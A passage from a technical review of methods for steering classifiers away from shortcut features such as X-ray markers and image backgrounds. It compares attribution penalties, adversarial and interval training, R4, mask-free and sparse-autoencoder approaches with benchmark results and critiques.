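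*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, a 2025 forum post, proposes a stricter rule. Developers could train on interpretability only if they ran their evaluations on the version of the model from before that training and kept that version equally available. The post argues that repeated rounds of detection and correction can leave behind whatever the detector misses. Testing the earlier version is less useful when the training uses an attribution penalty. A test of the unpenalised X-ray network would show that it relies on the marker, which was the reason for adding the penalty, but would not show whether the penalised network still does.

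## Do attribution penalties improve performance on new data, and do alternatives do better?

Someone who can say which pixels a model should ignore can also change those pixels during training and require the right answer anyway. Heo and colleagues argue that this works better than penalising attributions, because it acts directly on the model's output. Their objective adds the worst loss that any allowed change to the masked features can cause:

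task loss + α · max over ε of loss(f(x + m·ε), y)

Here m is the mask, y is the correct label, ε is a change of at most κ to each masked feature, and α corresponds to λ. The paper compares this with the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues plus ½β times the sum of the model's squared weights.

If the marker in the pneumonia model can take any value from 0 to 1, the output for a pneumonia patient with both lung signs lies between 1 and 1.5, and the added term uses 1, the least favourable value. For a healthy patient with neither sign, the output lies between 0 and 0.5, and the term uses 0.5. If the marker's weight is set to zero, the marker can no longer make either output less favourable.

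This loss also detects all three hand-made models that evaded attribution penalties in the previous section, if κ is large enough. The zero-slope model 3t² − 2t³ outputs 1 at t = 1. With κ = 1, the worst change lowers the output to 0. With κ = 0.1, it lowers the output only to 0.97, which is too small a drop to clearly indicate a problem.

Nobody can find the exact worst change to the masked features for a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. The simplest averages the loss over random noise in those features. The adversarial version takes seven gradient steps towards a higher loss. The interval version passes a range of values through the network layer by layer and obtains a range that must contain every possible output. This range can be much too wide. For example, if t lies between 0 and 1, a network that computes t − t always outputs 0, but interval arithmetic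 treats the two terms separately and gives a range from −1 to 1. Because the ranges become even looser in larger networks, Heo and colleagues recommend intervals only for networks with fewer than four layers.

### Why a gradient penalty needs a smooth model

A gradient of zero at a training example limits how much the output can change at other inputs only if the gradient changes slowly. If the slope for the marker changes by at most M per unit of brightness, moving the brightness by δ from that example changes the output by at most ½Mδ². For 3t² − 2t³, M is 6, so the limit between t = 0 and t = ½ is 0.75, and the actual change is 0.5. With M = 0.1, the limit would be 0.0125.

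Heo and colleagues' first theorem gives a similar result for Gaussian processes, which fit smooth surfaces to data. A length scale sets how far an input must move before the output changes much. The theorem assumes that the slope for the forbidden feature is zero at every training point. Changing this feature by δ still changes the output by at least an amount proportional to δ · r, where r is the average of 1/(length scale)². r is small only if the whole function is very smooth. In a neural network, the penalty on the weights also smooths the response to permitted features, which can reduce accuracy.

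The theorem is better read as describing how the change scales. It can't be a literal guarantee of a positive change for every dataset, because reversing the sign of all the targets reverses the sign of the change. The proof also relies on approximations.

The second theorem gives an upper bound for training on changed features:

change in output ≤ 2 · C · r · (largest distance) · (largest output)

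C is the largest distance, measured along the forbidden feature, from any input to the nearest input on which training achieved a low loss. If training succeeds everywhere, C is zero and the output can't change, however rough the function is. But the theorem treats C as given, so it doesn't show whether any of the three approximations makes C small.

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, training with intervals gave a nearly vertical boundary without the strong weight penalty that the gradient penalty had needed.

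### When many features are irrelevant

Random noise stops working when many irrelevant features carry the same information. Heo and colleagues consider a linear model that predicts y from D irrelevant features, each exactly equal to y in the training data, and one relevant feature, which equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. During training, they add independent noise of variance 1 to every irrelevant feature. The best prediction weights each feature by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. The precisions are 1 for each irrelevant feature and K for the relevant one, so the relevant feature gets the weight

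K / (K + D)

and the irrelevant ones share the rest. With K = 10, the relevant feature gets 0.91 if there is one irrelevant feature, 0.5 if there are ten, and 0.09 if there are a hundred. The noise in a hundred pixels averages out, and the model can still read the shortcut from their mean.

The result depends on the noise being independent across features. If the same random number shifted all the irrelevant features, they would act as a single feature with a precision of 1, and the relevant feature would get K/(K + 1) however large D is. Swapping or repainting a whole marker therefore works better than adding noise to its pixels. An adversarial change can also shift all the pixels in one direction, but with many pixels the search may not find the worst change.

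### How the methods compare

Heo and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets with known shortcuts. The first is a harder version of Decoy MNIST. They filled half of each image with a colour that reveals the digit and randomly swapped the two halves. The second contains photographs of healthy and diseased plant leaves, which ordinary networks classify partly by the solution in the background. The third, on which Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP, contains images of skin lesions, with coloured patches only beside benign ones. The fourth is a small part of Salient ImageNet, whose photographs have marked relevant and irrelevant regions.

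For the first three datasets, the table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The groups are the digits, the two leaf labels, and three kinds of lesion (malignant, benign with a patch, and benign without one). Each figure is a mean and standard deviation over three runs.

| Training method | Harder Decoy MNIST | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
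| Ordinary | 10.5 ± 5.4 | 54.8 ± 1.3 | 55.9 ± 2.3 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 46.2 ± 1.1 | 68.2 ± 1.4 | 60.2 ± 7.4 |
| CDEP | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 54.2 ± 24.7 | 60.9 ± 3.0 |
| Random noise | 19.5 ± 1.4 | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 55.2 ± 6.6 |
| Adversarial changes | 51.4 ± 0.3 | 78.5 ± 0.3 | 64.4 ± 4.3 |
| Intervals | 47.6 ± 2.0 | 73.8 ± 1.7 | 64.2 ± 1.2 |
| Adversarial changes + gradient penalty | 95.8 ± 0.4 | 76.7 ± 2.8 | 67.5 ± 1.1 |
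| Intervals + gradient penalty | 95.0 ± 0.6 | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 65.2 ± 1.8 |

Adversarial changes beat the gradient penalty on every dataset, but the most striking result came from combining the two on Decoy MNIST. The gradients suggest why the combination works. With the penalty alone, the typical gradient on the decoy was tiny but still about a quarter of that on the digit, so the penalty had mostly made the network less sensitive to everything. With intervals alone, the gradient on the decoy was large but only 5% of that on the digit.

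Researchers added noise to the relevant or the irrelevant regions of Salient ImageNet images and compared the effects on accuracy. Their score, which has a maximum of 100, is higher when a network depends more on the relevant regions. Ordinary training scored 47.9, the gradient penalty 52.5, adversarial changes 58.7 and the last two combined 65.0. The gradient penalty alone lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, while the combination lowered it only to 94.6%.

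Penalising integrated gradients, the method closest to SHAP in these tests, gave a worst-group accuracy of only 17.6% on Decoy MNIST. This is a single comparison on artificial data, but it does not support the idea that a better-founded attribution method makes a better penalty.

The tests favour these methods in some ways. For Decoy MNIST, the validation images had misleading decoys like those in the test images, so the researchers could choose settings using information that people often lack. The plant test replaces the background with a uniform colour, which resembles the changes that the perturbation methods train on.

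On skin lesions, part of the gain is a trade-off between benign and malignant cases. The network with ordinary training correctly classified 55.9% of benign lesions without a patch and 79.6% of malignant lesions. The network trained with adversarial changes and the gradient penalty correctly classified 69.6% and 70.4%. It raises fewer false alarms but misses more cancers, which may be a bad trade-off for a doctor.

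Heo and colleagues also painted over the patches on benign images and measured accuracy again. For the network trained on adversarial changes, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2%, close to its 65.4% on other benign lesions, so the network apparently still relied on the patch. For the network trained with intervals, accuracy fell less, from 98.5% to 81.6%, although the two networks had almost the same worst-group accuracy. Accuracy after painting over the patches varied by about 17 points between runs.

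None of the methods takes very much computation. On the skin lesions, training with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.2 times for intervals and 4.9 times for adversarial changes. Adding the gradient penalty to intervals raised the figure to 3.5 times, and adding it to adversarial changes raised it to 7.0 times.

### Penalising the steepest slope nearby

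Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, return to penalising gradients but try to close the gap between training examples. Their method, R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), searches a neighbourhood of each example and penalises the largest masked gradient it finds:

λ · max over ξ of ‖ m · ∇f(x + m·ξ) ‖²

where ξ is a change of limited size ε. For the zero-slope model, the gradient at t = 1 is 0, but the steepest slope within 0.1 of that point is 0.54, and within 0.5 it is 1.5. The penalty therefore notices the marker. If the masked gradient is at most g throughout the neighbourhood, changing the masked features within it can't change the output by more than g · ε.

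R4 has three versions, which parallel those of Heo and colleagues. The sampled version tries random changes and keeps the worst one, and the adversarial version searches by gradient steps. Both can miss the steepest point. The certified version passes intervals forward and backward through the network to get an upper limit on the gradient, so a small penalty guarantees a small gradient.

The paper defines the penalty inconsistently. The formula above uses the size of the gradient, but the descriptions of the three versions use how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood. In the pneumonia model, the marker's gradient is ½ everywhere, so a penalty on the change alone would be zero.

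The next table also gives worst-group accuracy. It uses the original Decoy MNIST, which has a grey swatch in one corner, so the figures are not comparable with those above. The "previous best" is Heo and colleagues' combination of intervals and the gradient penalty.

| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 52.5 ± 10.0 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 64.8 ± 20.6 |
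| Previous best | 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 76.0 ± 5.1 |
| R4, sampled | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 78.2 ± 4.5 | 66.5 ± 29.2 |
| R4, adversarial | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.2 ± 5.7 |
| R4, certified | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.3 ± 1.1 |

A version of R4 comes first on every dataset, but not always the same version, and having three gives the method more chances to come first. The spreads are also large. On plants, the sampled version's standard deviation is 29 points, and on skin lesions, the certified version's small lead over the previous best is well within the noise. The certified version's gain on Decoy MNIST is the clearest, but that version's accuracy fell quickly when the researchers added or removed network layers.

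Ghitu and colleagues also tested R4 on film reviews. They put the word "spielberg" in front of every positive training review and "jonah" in front of every negative one, then inserted one of the two at random in the test reviews. The adversarial version scored 83.0 ± 12.3 and the gradient penalty 64.7 ± 19.7. Ordinary training scored 0.1 with an average accuracy of 50%, which means that the model gave nearly every review the same label. A model that relied on the inserted words would instead get about half of each class right, so this baseline is hard to interpret.

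### Do the masks cause the gains?

A higher score on new data does not prove that the masks taught the model to use the right features. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers questions about photographs, and it can often guess the answer from the question alone. Several methods had trained models to rely on the image regions that people considered relevant, which improved accuracy on a test where the common answers differ from those in training. When Shrestha and colleagues gave such methods irrelevant or random regions instead, accuracy improved by about as much. They concluded that the extra loss had helped only by keeping the models from overfitting to the questions. A simpler regulariser that used no annotations came close to the best published results.

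Any attribution penalty should be compared with the same penalty using random guidance, but few have been. In Erion and colleagues' gene-expression experiment, the gain disappeared when a random network replaced the real gene relationships, so it depended on the real ones. Ferreira and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because their highest average score on new data came from guidance that hardly changed which words the classifiers relied on.

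Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, could also explain the gains from gradient penalties. Ghitu and colleagues varied both weight decay and the share of Decoy MNIST images that had masks. For every method tested except R4's certified version, worst-group accuracy depended strongly on weight decay and hardly at all on the share of masks. A few masks may be enough, as Ross and colleagues had found, but Ghitu and colleagues suspect that weight decay accounted for much of the success of earlier methods, or was at least indispensable. The certified version used no weight decay, and its accuracy collapsed only when it had no masks, which is good evidence that the masks mattered there.

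This also weakens another of the paper's comparisons. In its main test with fewer masks, the older methods got much worse while certified R4 held up. But that test also reduced weight decay in proportion to the masks, so the older methods lost some of both.

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that masks can work as intended. Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, a set of composite photographs in which every training image shows either a landbird on land or a waterbird on water. The labels therefore fit the bird and the background equally well. They trained networks to identify each, with the bird as the permitted region for the bird task and the background for the background task. Only 1% of the training images had bounding boxes.

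On test images of waterbirds on land, a network that answers "water" is right about the bird and wrong about the background, so a single network's accuracies on the two tasks add up to 100%. Without guidance, accuracy was 43.4% for birds and 56.6% for backgrounds. If guidance had only a regularisation effect that ignored what the masks show, it would lead to the same network for both tasks and could raise one accuracy only by lowering the other. Guidance raised both, to 56.1% for birds and 62.8% for backgrounds, so the content of the masks must have made a difference, though the network for birds was still wrong on 44% of these images.

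### Which attribution, loss and layer to guide

Rao and colleagues ran their main experiments on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two large collections of everyday photographs with bounding boxes around the objects. They compared input times gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and the built-in attributions of B-cos networks, whose design makes each prediction a weighted sum of the inputs. They also compared four losses and several layers.

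The paper proposes an energy loss, which rewards the network for the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. This loss gave the best balance between that share and classification accuracy. Another loss compares the attribution map with the box pixel by pixel, so it pushes the network to spread attribution over the whole box, including any background in the corners. The energy loss doesn't constrain where attribution falls within the box.

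B-cos networks were the easiest to guide at the input layer. The best one had 71.7% of its positive attribution inside the boxes, with an F1 score of 79.4%. Ordinary networks guided by input times gradient reached 55.8%, with an F1 score of 69.0%. All the networks were easy to guide at the last layer. Guiding a B-cos network at a middle layer improved its input-level attributions almost as much as guiding it at the input layer, and training was 1.7 times as fast.

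On PASCAL VOC, training with boxes for just 25 images, or 1% of the training set, raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points and lowered F1 by only 0.3.

These comparisons mostly show how easily a training loss can move attributions, because the researchers measured success on the same attributions they guided. Classification on ordinary test photographs usually got slightly worse, although some configurations gained up to 1.4 points of F1. A small drop is expected because the background is as informative in the test photographs as in the training ones.

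### Imperfect masks and several shortcuts

Ghitu and colleagues enlarged, shrank, shifted and misplaced the masks used to train R4. Enlarging the masks did the most damage, because larger masks also keep the model from using relevant features. Shrinking them had little effect, which is surprising for Decoy MNIST, where every uncovered pixel of the swatch still reveals the digit. Misplaced masks also lowered accuracy, especially when the masks were large. Since certified R4 had needed only a small share of the masks, Ghitu and colleagues recommend focusing on the quality of masks rather than the number.

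Rao and colleagues found that enlarging the bounding boxes by up to 50% hardly affected the energy loss. This agrees with the R4 result, because a larger box, like a smaller mask, lets the model use more of the image. It is therefore usually better to permit a region when unsure about it, unless it may contain the shortcut.

A mask can only cover shortcuts that somebody knows about. *A Whac-a-mole dilemma* (Li and colleagues, 2023), cited by Ghitu and colleagues, found that suppressing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. Suppose a linear model is trained on X-rays in which a lung sign, the metal marker and a particular image contrast always occur together, and the correct output is 1 when they are present. Weight decay then gives each feature a weight of ⅓. If a penalty removes the marker, the other two get ½ each. The model's output for a healthy patient whose X-ray has that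 contrast but not the lung sign or the marker then rises from ⅓ to ½.

Ghitu and colleagues reply that this is a problem of finding the shortcuts, and that their method works once the masks cover them. That is true, but finding the shortcuts is the harder job, and their method doesn't do it. Masks that cover everything outside the lungs, as in ISNet, address many unknown shortcuts at once, but not contrast, which also affects the lungs.

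### Masks that nobody draws

Two methods from 2026 replace human annotators with a second model. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ALIGN, which alternates between training a classifier and training a network that makes masks. The mask network is trained to find a small, smooth region of the image. The classifier should be confident in the correct class when it is given only that region, and unconfident when it is given only the rest. The classifier is then trained to match its Grad-CAM heatmap to this region.

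The method that generates the masks has no information about which features the classifier should not use. If the classifier recognises pneumonia by the metal marker, the region that produces its highest confidence includes the marker, and the next round of training would strengthen its reliance on the marker.

Hong and colleagues trained models on each of four photograph collections and tested them on each of the other three, giving 12 combinations. ALIGN had the highest accuracy of the five methods in eight combinations but did worse than ordinary training in the other four. Its average accuracy was 65.9%, against 64.6% for ordinary training. They report no measure of spread for these results.

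The paper also includes something close to Shrestha and colleagues' control, a meaningless mask made from each pixel's brightness. Averaged over all eight datasets, accuracy was 84.2% with ALIGN's learned masks, 82.8% without masks and 82.4% with brightness masks. Masks from a general-purpose segmentation model averaged 82.1%, so the outlines of objects were no better than no masks. On one dataset, though, the brightness mask gave an accuracy of 86.90%, almost the same as the learned mask's 86.91% and higher than the 85.61% without masks. All these figures come from test images of the same kind as the training images.

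*Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification* (Yang, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, gets its masks from a model trained on images and text, which locates the object named by the label. This avoids the circularity in ALIGN, because the classifier has no influence on the masks. The method, Right for the Right Regions, first trains the classifier normally, then adds a loss that compares the classifier's class activation map (a coarse heatmap from the last layer) with the mask. Yang reports consistent gains over ordinary training and three rival methods on Decoy MNIST, Waterbirds and photographs of meat dishes.

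The loss treats both maps as probability distributions, but it only weakly pushes the classifier's map to match the other. It scales the classifier's map to values between 0 and 1 and then applies a softmax, so no location can get more than e ≈ 2.7 times the probability of another. On a 7 × 7 grid with an object that fills 12 of the 49 cells, even a perfect map, with 1 in every object cell and 0 elsewhere, would put only 47% of the probability on the object.

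### Methods without masks

Other methods require only labels for whether each image contains the shortcut, not masks showing where it is. Group-robust training, for example, minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Heo and colleagues tested one such method, which had a worst-group accuracy of 28.1% on their Decoy MNIST and 58.5% on skin lesions, below their combined methods on both. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because masks provide more information. Group methods also need training examples in which the shortcut would lead to the wrong prediction, such as pneumonia patients without the marker, so masks are most valuable when the training data contain no such examples.

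*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) adds a sparse autoencoder to a trained classifier without changing the classifier itself. The autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses the classifier's last intermediate values as a larger number of units, few of which are active at once. The method zeroes the 1% of units whose activity correlates most with the shortcut and converts the rest back into intermediate values, which the original classifier uses to finish the prediction.

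With 25 labelled images per group, the autoencoder raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 74.9% on skin lesions and from 67.9% to 83.3% on Waterbirds. The worst group on skin lesions is malignant lesions with a patch, so this experiment measures how often the network classifies such lesions as benign, a dangerous error that could not be measured with Rieger and colleagues' data. With so few labels, the two rival methods, which retrain all or part of the classifier on balanced groups, did worse on skin lesions than no correction. With 200 images per group, the better of them almost matched the autoencoder. The autoencoder also helped AlexNet, an older network, but on Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy only from 20.2% to 41.2%, and both rivals did better.

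For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, accuracy stayed high until the researchers had muted more than 70% of the units. They take this as a sign that the shortcut and the relevant features are well separated, but it could also mean that most units hardly affect the prediction. Muting the same number of randomly chosen units would help distinguish these explanations.
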